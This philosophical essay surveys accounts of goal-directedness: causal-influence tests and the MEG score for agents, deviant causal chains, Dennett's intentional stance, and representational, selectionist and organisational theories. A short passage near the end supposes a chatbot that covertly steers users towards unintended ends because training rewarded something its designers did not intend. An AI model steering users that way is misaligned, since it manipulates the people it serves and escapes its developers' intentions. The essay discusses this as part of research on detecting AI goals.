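According to Kenton and colleagues, the rock does not adapt. It would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is trying to influence something only if it would behave differently were its actions to have different consequences. An ordinary thermostat fails this test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat passes only when considered together with the process that created it.

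This handles the rock example, but it also changes the claim. Pursuit now depends both on what a system's behaviour causes and on whether the system behaves that way because of those effects.

Donald Davidson described a harder case in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the movement that got him what he wanted, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* compares the movement to one caused by a muscle twitch or a gust of wind.

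Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. It is mainly a problem for the causal theory of action, which has to explain how desires and beliefs must cause behaviour for them to cause it "in the right way". The deviation can also occur after the bodily movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Few people would say that he killed his enemy intentionally, even though he fired the shot intentionally.

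The climber is also a problem for the adaptation test. If he had known from the start that a safety latch would hold his partner whatever his hands did, the wicked thought would never have occurred to him, and he would have kept his grip. His behaviour therefore depends on its consequences, and he passes the test if it requires only that behaviour change when its consequences do. But suppose the rope ran through a device that released the partner when the climber squeezed. A man trying to drop his partner would squeeze, but the unnerved climber's hands would still go slack. The test therefore has to require that behaviour change in a way that would bring about the outcome.

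### Control during the act

Alfred Mele, a leading defender of the causal theory of action, suggests that an intention must cause the movement immediately, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. He develops the idea with imaginary "Promethean" agents, whose brains have a mechanism that passes on commands coming straight from an intention and blocks those coming from nervousness (described in Löhrer 2016, *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*). Löhrer objects that this requirement excludes too much, since an athlete or an exam candidate may do their best only because they are nervous. Mele could reply that the athlete's nerves strengthen the command without replacing it. That seems right, but he would then have to say how much nerves may contribute.

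Mele and Paul Moser also proposed that an intentional action must follow the agent's plan. The gunman's plan contained no pigs, so this condition correctly implies that he didn't kill the victim intentionally. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that one can always invent a new accident to fit a more detailed plan. If the plan is to hit the victim in the chest, the bullet can strike a bulletproof vest and knock her onto a knife. Even following the plan exactly may not be enough. In Di Nucci's last variation, the bullet goes where the gunman intended, but only because an invisible superhero grabbed it halfway and guided it there. The gunman never controlled the killing, and Di Nucci thinks all these cases share that lack of control.

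Di Nucci takes this idea from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1978 that an action differs from a mere movement in what happens while the movement is going on. In his view, behaviour is purposive when something is ready to make adjustments that compensate for interference, even if no adjustments occur. A driver who coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, may never touch the wheel or the brake, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to intervene. The climber isn't guiding his hands because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action points out, he wouldn't let go any differently if the rope were stickier.

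Mele answers that the driver must want or intend something about the car's motion, or he would have nothing to be happy with, and that it is natural to count this desire or intention as a cause of the coasting. Di Nucci replies that the driver needs only an intention to get home, not an intention to coast. But the intention to get home is still a mental state, and it determines what counts as interference. Guidance therefore probably still involves inner states, but they steer a movement instead of starting it.

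It is also unclear what counts as compensating. Grigore (2022), in *Explaining Actions*, raises this objection against Arthur Collins, who argued in 1984 that we explain actions by the outcomes they secure against obstacles. Collins takes as his model a body that keeps its temperature steady, and extends it to a helmsman who holds a course in shifting winds and then to someone who turns on a light. Grigore asks how such a body differs from a thing whose temperature stays constant because its surroundings don't affect it. She answers that the body *responds* to the cold through a chain of causes. But Collins won't commit to a causal link between the wind and what the helmsman does. In the light example, the only thing to compensate for is that the light is off, and in that sense almost any change compensates for something.

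Frankfurt is less exposed to this objection because he does speak of causal mechanisms, but his view needs the same distinction. The rock in the pipe stops the water whether the pressure is high or low, and an account of guidance has to explain why this isn't a series of successful corrections. The natural explanation is that nothing in the rock changes in response to the pressure in order to keep the water back. But the words "in order to" assume what the explanation was supposed to explain, and if they are removed, a rubber plug that swells when wet would count as a case of guidance.

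### Dancing for rain

Suppose a woman dances to end a drought. She dances harder as the crops fail, and she would stop if it rained. Nothing she does can affect the weather. Most people would say she is pursuing rain by a hopeless method. But MacDermott and colleagues would have to give her a score of zero, because they prove that no system can be goal-directed towards something it can't influence.

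The dancer's case differs from ordinary failure. An archer who misses could have hit, since her aim affects where the arrow goes, and the causal account requires only influence. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses ordinary failure to reject the idea that a future goal causes the behaviour that leads to it. People pursue goals they never reach, and a goal that is never reached never exists, so it can't have caused the pursuit. Such failures show that pursuit doesn't require success, and the dancer's case seems to show that it doesn't require a chance of success either.

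A defender of the causal account can best reply by appealing to the effect the dancer believes in. In the causal graph of her own view of the world, an arrow runs from dancing to rain, and dancing is a sensible way to get it. This explains why we say that she is after rain and not the dust she kicks up. The drawback is that pursuit now depends on how the agent represents the world, so an investigator has to discover her beliefs before identifying her goal. Her behaviour alone may not reveal either, because a woman who wanted the drought to continue, and who believed that dancing kept the rain away, might dance in the same way. The reply also doesn't cover someone who dances because she takes dancing to be a *sign* of rain, as the evidential account allows, since even her own graph has no arrow from the dance to the weather.

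A defender of the causal account might instead widen the environment to include the village, which the dance perhaps holds together through the drought. But the dancer may not care about that, and the causal account would then be wrong about her goal. A defender might also consider possible worlds in which dancing does bring rain, but this makes the requirement of influence too easy to meet, because almost any act would influence almost anything in some world. Nor does it help with goals that are impossible in every world, such as squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians attempted for centuries before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it couldn't be done.

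A defender of the causal account can also insist that the dancer is trying to bring rain but not pursuing it. That is consistent, but it keeps the claim true by narrowing the meaning of "pursue". Anyone who wants to know what a system is trying to do would then need another word and another measure.

### Goals reached in the act

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguished making from doing. Making aims at something beyond the activity, such as a house, while doing aims only at doing the thing well. Someone who dances for the sake of dancing isn't trying to produce any further result. Promises raise the same difficulty. Suppose a man has promised to repay a friend £20 on Friday. If a stranger gives the friend £20 on Thursday, the friend is just as well off, but the man still hasn't kept his promise. His goal was to repay the money himself, and repaying it is keeping the promise,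 rather than causing it to be kept later.

Some psychologists define a goal as an external effect, which rules out the goal of simply moving in a certain way. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, tested whether ordinary observers think of goals this way. They showed 128 American adults a cartoon character that jumped and slid from side to side. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and all 26 said that the character intended to sort the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said that the character intended the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide", while 33 suggested some outside goal, such as catching something out of view.

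People who named different goals also made different predictions. Among those who saw the empty scene, 84% of the people who named only movement as the goal gave answers consistent with expecting the pattern to continue. Of those who named an outside goal, 58% did, which is close to chance. In a second experiment, a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path, and none of the 30 viewers said he intended the movements. When Tim moved by himself, 14 of 30 viewers said he intended them.

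The experiments show which goals people attribute to Tim, but he is a cartoon and has no real goals against which to check their answers. Anyone who agrees with Dennett that goals are tied to useful interpretation should still take the result seriously, because people who saw the movements themselves as Tim's goal made definite predictions from that interpretation.

A defender of the causal account could count an act among its own effects, so that a utility function can reward the dancing itself. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this because, if the available utility functions are rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions. A metronome, for example, would get the highest possible score for pursuing ticking. They mention that one could penalise complicated utility functions instead, and Schachner and Carey's explanation of their results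 suggests how. Any movement fits some movement-based goal, so each particular goal of this kind starts out very improbable. Observers should infer one only when the movements are clearly intentional and serve no plausible outside goal. This rule is sensible for watching people, but it requires already knowing that the movements are intentional, which is the question at issue with a metronome or an unfamiliar machine.

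The other good reply replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, as Hedden does in decision theory. Repaying the money doesn't cause the man to keep his promise, but whether he keeps it depends on whether he repays. The same reply covers dances and the respectful knock on a door. But it gives up most of the idea that goal pursuit is "a particular causal effect on the environment". An ordinary causal graph also can't represent this dependence. Its arrows connect separate variables, and repaying the money and keeping the promise aren't separate in the required way. The metronome problem also returns, because ticking depends on ticking.

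### Mental sums and refraining

Someone who works out 17 × 24 in her head may have no interest in changing anything outside it. She multiplies 17 by 20, holds 340 in mind, adds 68 and arrives at 408. Each step affects the next, so the example only counts against the requirement that the effect be "on the environment". A defender can say that her memory is part of the environment of whatever process chooses the next step. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, since they allow any variable in a causal model to be a target and hope to apply their score to the internal states of neural networks. But the defender then has to decide where the agent stops and its environment begins. The skin roughly marks that boundary for a person moving about a room, but there is no boundary as obvious inside the head.

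The causal account can count refraining as having an effect, even though a person who does nothing seems to have none. It treats keeping still as one value of the decision variable and compares it with the others. If a guest keeps her hands in her pockets so as not to break a vase, her behaviour influences whether the vase survives, because it would have been at risk if she had picked it up. But every other guest who didn't pick up the vase also influenced its survival in this sense, and most of them weren't thinking about it, so influence again doesn't settle who was pursuing which goal.

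Omissions are a more direct problem for the causal theory of action. Di Nucci reports Carolina Sartorio's example of a bystander who lets a child drown. Sartorio argues that the bystander fails to jump in because he never forms an intention to jump, not because he forms an intention to stay where he is. If she is right, the omission lacks the mental cause that the causal theory requires. The argument is more convincing for a bystander who dithers than for someone who has resolved not to smoke and has to keep reminding himself of his resolution.

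### Purposes without causes

Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, George Wilson, Scott Sehon and G. F. Schueler, conclude from difficulties like these that explaining an action by its purpose isn't causal explanation. Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, and that they involve a distinctive knowledge of what one is doing. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) favors her approach over the theories that others have built on Frankfurt's.

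In Sehon's version, an interpreter identifies an agent's purpose by looking for the goal that her behaviour would serve best and that would be most worth having, given what she believes and the rest of what we know about her. Löhrer illustrates this with Sally, who presses a key and deletes the philosophy paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key was an excellent way to delete the paper, but attributing that goal to her would make her far less rational overall than supposing that she meant to save it and pressed the key by mistake.

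Davidson's challenge to such views is to explain what makes it true that Larry went to the barber for the haircut and not for the cream soda. In Mele's version, Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning: it suits his schedule, and it will repay a neighbour who woke him with her mower at dawn. He mows for only one of them. Mele answers that Al mows to get revenge if his desire for revenge and his belief that mowing will achieve it together cause him to mow. Here too, they must cause it "in the right way", to exclude cases like the climber's.

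Sehon and Löhrer answer with counterfactuals, which they think depend on the agent's purposes and not on inner causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health. Al is a harder case because, in Mele's story, each of his reasons disposes him to mow independently of the other. Even if he is mowing for revenge, he might well have mowed this morning without the grudge. A supporter of Sehon has to look for subtler differences, such as whether Al would have waited if the neighbour had been away until the afternoon and mowing then had suited Al equally well.

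Löhrer thinks that such details will usually settle the matter, and that when they run out the causal theorist is no better off, since he can't watch the chain of events from Al's brain to the mower. He considers the dispute a stalemate in which each side cites its own kind of fact. But the causal theory seems to have a modest advantage. The chain can't be observed in practice, but an investigator who accepts the theory at least knows what to look for. The rival fact, that Al directed his mowing at revenge, comes close to restating what we wanted explained. However, nobody has yet defined "the right way" in purely causal terms.

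The argument about inner causes makes little difference to the claim about effects. Al's mowing shortens the grass and annoys the neighbour whichever reason he acts on, so we can't tell his reason from the effects. Deviant chains and Sartorio's bystander also mainly concern what goes on inside the agent, although the climber shows that a wanted effect isn't enough for pursuit even when the desire for it helped cause it. The main threats to the claim are the rain dancer and the promise-keeper, whoever is right about inner causes. Sehon's method does bear on the dancer, though. With it, we judge whether an act suits a goal given what the agent believes, so we can conclude that she dances for rain without finding any effect on the weather.

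### Testing for pursuit without counting successes

If pursuit were measured by success, the rock and the climber would get the highest score and the dancer would get zero. MacDermott and colleagues' score instead measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always reaches it, so the measure can detect an animal that is systematically mistaken about where the cheese is. But it doesn't distinguish that animal from one that is avoiding cheese, and it still gives the dancer zero. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean that a system lacks it.

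A better test for the dancer would be to persuade her that singing brings rain and dancing doesn't. If she then starts to sing, that is good evidence that she was dancing for rain, even though neither affects the weather. A similar change of belief would distinguish the climber from a murderer, as the squeeze-release device did. This test is harder to run on a mouse, which has to learn what works by seeing it work.

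## Rival accounts of what makes an outcome a goal

Changing the dancer's beliefs can reveal that her goal was rain, but it doesn't explain what made rain her goal, rather than the dust she raised or her tired legs. Philosophers have looked for the answer in the pattern of a system's behaviour, how an observer can best predict that behaviour, what the system represents internally, its ancestry, and how it maintains itself.

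### Persistence under disturbance

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that a homing torpedo has a purpose of its own but a clock doesn't. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A clock's movement is orderly but leads to no such condition. Since "may interpret" is vague, they also describe a mechanism, negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. If the torpedo veers left of a ship, signals from the ship turn it right.

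Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel wanted a single account of goal-directedness to cover people, organisms without minds, and machines. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) defines the two properties these accounts rely on. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it responds to disturbances, within some range, in ways that keep it on course for the outcome. Nagel's example is the water in human blood, which stays at about 90%. When a person drinks, the kidneys remove water faster, and when a person sweats, the muscles release more water.

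On this account, a system can have a goal without having a mind, without a future event causing the present, and without a designer who intended that goal. Tugby mentions Rosenblueth and Wiener's later example of a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes. An investigator with this view would disturb the system in many ways and record how often it still reached the outcome.

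But a marble in a bowl also passes the test, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several versions of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. Two independent variables govern a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the temperature. If the condition demands two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet has them. If the forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the state of the blood.

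Nagel's final version required the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. A steam engine's governor meets this requirement, since it stops regulating the speed when someone disconnects it. But a marble in a bowl also meets it, since the marble stops returning to the bottom when someone shatters the bowl. Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to describe goal-directedness without reference to value.

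A defender could instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A marble would score low because it may stop when it meets a pebble, while a falcon flies around an obstacle. This seems to me the most reasonable reply, though it means that nearly everything that settles into a stable state has a goal to some small extent. Nagel thought that a concept that applied so widely would be useless.

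Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1963. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. There is no mouse for it to home in on, and its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the similar case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

It is hard to define a cat's goal by what the cat would have done in other circumstances. A cat waiting for a mouse that never appears would have chased one, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream. And if its owner would have brought out salmon just as a mouse appeared, the cat would have ignored the mouse it had been waiting for. Adding "provided that nothing interferes" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list everything that might interfere, and if interference means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse,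 the statement is trivially true. Tugby points out that philosophers met the same obstacles when they tried to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck a glass. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains such conditionals, and that they can't define it. Investigators could then keep using disturbances as tests, but this leaves open what they are testing for.

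### Prediction by an observer

Dennett judges whether a system has goals by how well assuming that it has them predicts its behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes his criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its circuits. The approach also helps with Scheffler's cat, because an observer can interpret its crouching on one afternoon in light of everything else it does.

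The standard objection is that anything can be described in this way. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, a goal at which it would be very successful. A mathematical result from research on inferring goals from behaviour supports the same objection. A utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with any behaviour, since no act is then better than any other.

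But Dennett requires the description to be *useful*, and the rock's supposed goal doesn't help anyone predict where it will roll. The objection therefore defeats only the much weaker view that a system has every goal one could consistently attribute to it. It is harder to say who must find the description useful. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need to attribute goals to anything, even to predict people. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss something real. It could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he places an order without noticing that many other movements would have placed the same order.

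Abel and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from the problem. They argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of choices that an investigator has to make first. They take an agent to need four things, and each depends on such a choice:

- **A boundary.** A person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- **Being the source of its own action.** Whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables the investigator puts in the causal graph.
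- **A goal.** Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones like the rock's.
- **Adaptation to its inputs.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues are probably right that measurement depends on these choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but people who specify their frames can agree on every speed. Some frames may also be better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that investigators might choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains, though they haven't yet defined reference frames formally or proved their claim. The argument doesn't favour Dennett in particular, since someone who looks for goals inside a system also has to decide where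 the system ends.

A separate worry is that people see purpose too readily. Okasha cites psychological studies that suggest this bias appears in early childhood. He raises the possibility that a tadpole's development and a person's plans have nothing in common except that both seem to us aimed at something. Dennett can answer that his test is predictive success, which is harder to achieve than an impression of purpose.

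List would make Dennett's view less dependent on observers. He treats successful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. This makes little difference to the tests, since on either version an investigator compares how well a goal and its rivals predict behaviour, as formal versions of Dennett's view do. But on List's version an investigator can make excellent predictions and still be wrong about whether the system has a goal, so some further fact must determine whether it has one.

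### Inner representation of the goal

One candidate for what makes an outcome a goal is an inner state that represents it. In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve a goal, and that we extend the concept to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Okasha defends a broader version, in which the inner state needn't be conscious or much like a desire. In the simplest case, a system represents the goal, compares it with how things are, and acts to reduce the difference.

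The main advantage of this view is that a representation can exist when the thing it represents doesn't. The cat is waiting for a mouse because it has a mouse in mind, whether or not there is one behind the wall. The salmon can likewise be heading for a stream that has dried up, if something in the salmon represents the stream. By contrast, a torpedo that only follows a ship's signal has nothing to guide it when the signal stops.

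Many researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" in this sense. Okasha describes Carolyn Ristau's work on piping plovers, which pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches their young. The display varies with where the predator is and how it moves, and Ristau argues that the best explanation is that the bird wants to lead the predator away.

Explanations by beliefs and desires can go wrong. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the route before setting off. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic. That seems right about the apparent planning, but the spider might still have the prey as its goal and follow the rule to reach it. Anyone defending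 a representational account has to explain whether the experiments ruled out only the planning or also the goal.

Nagel objected that the account leaves out too much of biology. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but nothing in the tadpole is much like a wish to be one. Okasha replies that an inner state can represent an outcome without resembling a wish, but he admits that the tadpole's genes would then have to represent the adult frog, which is controversial. The alternative is to deny that development is goal-directed. Okasha is willing to accept something like this, because he thinks that if the processes biologists have called goal-directed don't share an inner mechanism, they aren't a single natural kind.

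*Mistakes in action* objects more generally that such definitions confuse what needs explaining with one possible explanation. Birds may build nests by following a few simple rules, or they may rely on memory and learning. Biologists should find out which, and we prejudge the matter if we define only the birds that rely on memory and learning as goal-directed. A defender can reply that scientists often define things by their hidden structure, as chemists define water. But chemists first had to discover that samples of water share a structure, and nobody has yet shown this for goals.

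An investigator who accepts the representational account has to find the inner state and show that it guides behaviour. A correlation isn't enough, whether in a brain or a language model. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) shows why, using simulated creatures that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Their brains had at most eight elements, including two sensors and two motors. After 60,000 generations of selection and mutation, 13 of 50 populations had evolved creatures that never made a mistake.

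The natural description of these creatures, that they are trying to catch small blocks, predicts their behaviour perfectly, but they have very little room to represent anything. In a similar task, even creatures with ten hidden elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about their surroundings beyond what their sensors supplied. A researcher who reads such information out of a brain has also chosen in advance which features of the world to look for, and the brain may not use that information at all. To show that it does, she would have to change the inner state and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

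### A history of selection

On a historical account, the creatures can have a goal without having representations. They behave as they do because their ancestors survived by catching small blocks, so catching small blocks is what the behaviour is for. Larry Wright gave the best-known formula in the 1970s: a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. Either natural selection or learning can satisfy the second condition. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 version, a trait's function is the effect that led earlier copies of the trait to be reproduced.

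This account excludes the marble, since no benefit to earlier marbles explains why marbles roll downhill. It also explains error. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped frogs' ancestors survive by carrying information about flies. Carrying that information is still the pattern's function when a frog snaps at a pellet, so the frog has made a mistake.

However, an effect that selection favoured may not be the goal. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took this to be their goal. He thought the function of the behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since it normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he agrees with Wright's main point. If constant light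 merely accompanies the benefit, we could know the plankton's ancestry perfectly, and so know why the behaviour evolved, without knowing what its goal is.

Okasha notes that when the goal leads to the benefit, selection favours both, so a biologist can identify the function with the goal. But selection also favours every other step in the causal chain, so choosing one as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. For example, catching flies gives frogs food, which keeps them alive, and their ancestors benefited from all three.

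The most famous objection comes from a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate walks to his house, greets his friends and sits down to write. On a purely historical account, it has no goals even when it reaches for a pen, because it has no ancestors and has learned nothing.

Millikan accepts this conclusion. She regards her account as a theory of what purposes are in the actual world, where nothing like the duplicate exists, not as an analysis of how we would talk about such a case. Philosophers who allow learning to confer functions can add that the duplicate would soon acquire some. These are fair replies to the charge that the theory sounds absurd. But a psychologist who watched the duplicate during its first hour could predict its behaviour just as accurately as Davidson's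 by attributing the same goals, so whatever makes those predictions work is already present in the duplicate.

Patrick Butlin, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, and Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have applied the historical approach to the question of what AI models' internal states represent. On this approach, training takes the place of natural selection. An internal state represents grapefruits if training preserved it because it carried information about grapefruits.

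A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, argues that an AI system's functions depend on its present use rather than its training history. On this account, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if its makers trained it to predict the next word. Its parts have whatever functions contribute to this, whether or not anyone knows about them. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and the minerals in it served that purpose by forming plates that resist fractures, although the builders didn't know about the plates. The abstract's main argument is that researchers who study the insides of AI models mostly want to explain how well the models perform the tasks people now use them for.

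This would be a poor account of a system's own goals, though it may be a good account of what the parts of a tool are supposed to do. If a chatbot reliably steered its users towards something nobody intended, its "deployment function" would still be to answer questions, and the steering would count as a malfunction. Anyone worried about unintended goals wants to know what the system is steering towards. The weapon that kills the wrong people raises the same problem. A training history is more informative because it can show that training rewarded something other than what the designers intended.

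### Keeping oneself going

Another approach looks for goals in how a system's parts depend on one another. In about half of Albantakis's 13 successful populations of creatures, the brain's elements fed back into one another, while in the rest signals ran only from sensors to motors. Both designs had the same history of selection and did the task perfectly, but Albantakis argues that only the first contains a unified system, separate from its surroundings, to which a goal could matter. She measures unity with a method from integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness, but others have also taken this general approach.

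In the organisational account that Barandiaran and Rama defend, a part has a function because the rest of the organism relies on it. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them. This gives a standard for how the heart *should* work now, whatever its ancestors did, so the duplicate's heart can malfunction too.

They extend the idea from organs to behaviour. Performing a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large web of habits that support one another must meet certain conditions to continue. Goals connect particular movements to the upkeep of the whole web.

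For Barandiaran and Rama, whether a state is a goal depends on how behaviour starts, proceeds and stops, and not only on whether the system tends towards that state. If tending towards a state were enough, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Someone who finds a €50 note in the street wasn't walking there in order to find it, but she does bend down to pick it up. If she drops it, she will try again, try differently, or give up and turn to something else. A broken washing machine that repeats one programme forever does none of these things. Barandiaran and Rama think even a working machine lacks goals of its own if failure has no consequences for it.

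Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake babies make at about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A. If a goal were just the state that behaviour leads to, we would have to say that the baby wanted to reach A. Barandiaran and Rama can say that the baby wanted the toy, and that a well-practised reach no longer served that goal.

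People also pursue goals that harm them. A hunger striker is clearly pursuing a goal, but not that of maintaining her body. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that her fast sustains the commitments that make her who she is. But by that standard, almost anything a person does repeatedly sustains some part of her identity, including the smoking she is trying to give up. The account makes definite predictions only if an investigator can map the web of habits before deciding what the person's goals are. The investigator could do this by interrupting one activity and recording which others break down, but would also have to observe what happens after success and failure.

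### Action that can go wrong

*Mistakes in action* also makes errors central, defining goal-directed action as action that can be correct or mistaken. Its leading example is blood clotting. Platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids that a damaged blood vessel exposes, not directly to the injury. When the same sequence appears on a fatty plaque in an uninjured artery, a clot may form there and block the artery. Clots can also form too late or grow too large. Predators and parasites exploit such mistakes, as when a Venus flytrap attracts flies by smelling like food.

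The proposal covers blood clotting as well as human action because it requires neither inner representations nor a particular evolutionary history. It excludes a marble in a bowl because nothing the marble does is premature or misdirected. On this proposal, as on Bedau's account, a description of goal-directedness needs some standard of better and worse.

But a clot in the wrong place is a mistake only because clotting is *for* preventing blood loss. *Mistakes in action* assumes that organisms have survival goals such as this one, and judges their actions against those goals. The proposal therefore can't by itself explain what makes an outcome a goal. For that it would need something like a history of selection or an organisation that maintains itself. It is still a useful guide to recognising goal-directed action, because an investigator could imitate the sign to which a system responds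 and check whether the system acts when it shouldn't.

### Four cases, and the causal account

The bacterium in the table below swims in straight runs and then tumbles into a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is increasing, so on average it moves towards more sugar. To do this, it needs a chemical record of how much sugar there was a moment ago. If that record represents anything, it represents the recent past, not the sugar-rich place where the bacterium ends up.

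| What makes an outcome a goal | Ball in a bowl | Heat-seeking missile | Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Exact duplicate with no past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Has a goal, unless some further condition excludes it | Has a goal | Has a goal | Has goals |
| Successful interpretation | No goal, since physics predicts it as well | Has a goal if that is the better way to predict it | Has a goal if that is the better way to predict it | Has goals |
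| Inner representation | No goal | Has a goal only if an inner state stands for the target | Doubtful | Has goals, unless representation itself needs a history |
| History of selection | No goal | Has one only through its designers or its training | Has a goal | No goals until it learns |
| Self-maintaining organisation | No goal | No goal of its own | Swimming serves the cell's upkeep, but there is no web of habits | Has goals |

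Only the duplicate case separates the historical account from all the others, and no laboratory can build a duplicate. The missile case is more useful in practice, because anyone who denies that the missile has a goal must think that having one requires more than steering reliably towards a target. An investigator can then look for whatever else they think it requires.

All five accounts are compatible with the causal account if they are meant only to identify *which* outcome is the goal, because one can add that a system pursues this outcome only if the system's behaviour can influence it. Any of the five competes with the causal account if someone takes it to be enough for pursuit.

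The persistence and selection accounts are the easiest to combine with the causal account. A system that corrects for disturbances influences the outcome in doing so. Although Rosenblueth and colleagues insisted that purpose is independent of causality, they defined a system's output as the changes it produces in its surroundings, which is a causal notion. Natural selection can favour behaviour for an effect only if the behaviour used to have that effect. The selection and causal accounts still conflict over individuals in changed circumstances, such as the salmon, which can't reach its stream by swimming as its ancestors did.

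Interpretationist accounts can agree or disagree with the causal account. MacDermott and colleagues combine the two, but Dennett's observer attributes beliefs as well as desires. If he assumes that a rain dancer believes dancing brings rain, he can predict her very well by supposing that she wants rain, even though her dancing doesn't cause it.

Barandiaran and Rama's version of the organisational account competes with the causal account because it allows goals that cannot be reached. For example, a bird may keep flying to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a young musician may keep training to play in a concert hall that no longer exists.

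The representational account is the most serious rival to the causal account. An inner state can represent rain and guide a person's behaviour whether or not anything she does affects the weather. It can also guide her through her beliefs about signs, as when Cheryl doesn't eat her banana because she fears what eating it would indicate.

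## Two formal measures built on causal models

Two groups of computer scientists have turned the idea of goal pursuit as causal influence into procedures an investigator could carry out. Kenton and colleagues classify something as an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would lead it to change its decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues calculate how much better than chance a candidate goal predicts a system's choices, a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Both papers start from Dennett's view of agents, and two researchers worked on both, but the procedures can give opposite results for the same system.

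### Moving the cheese

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and steps left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

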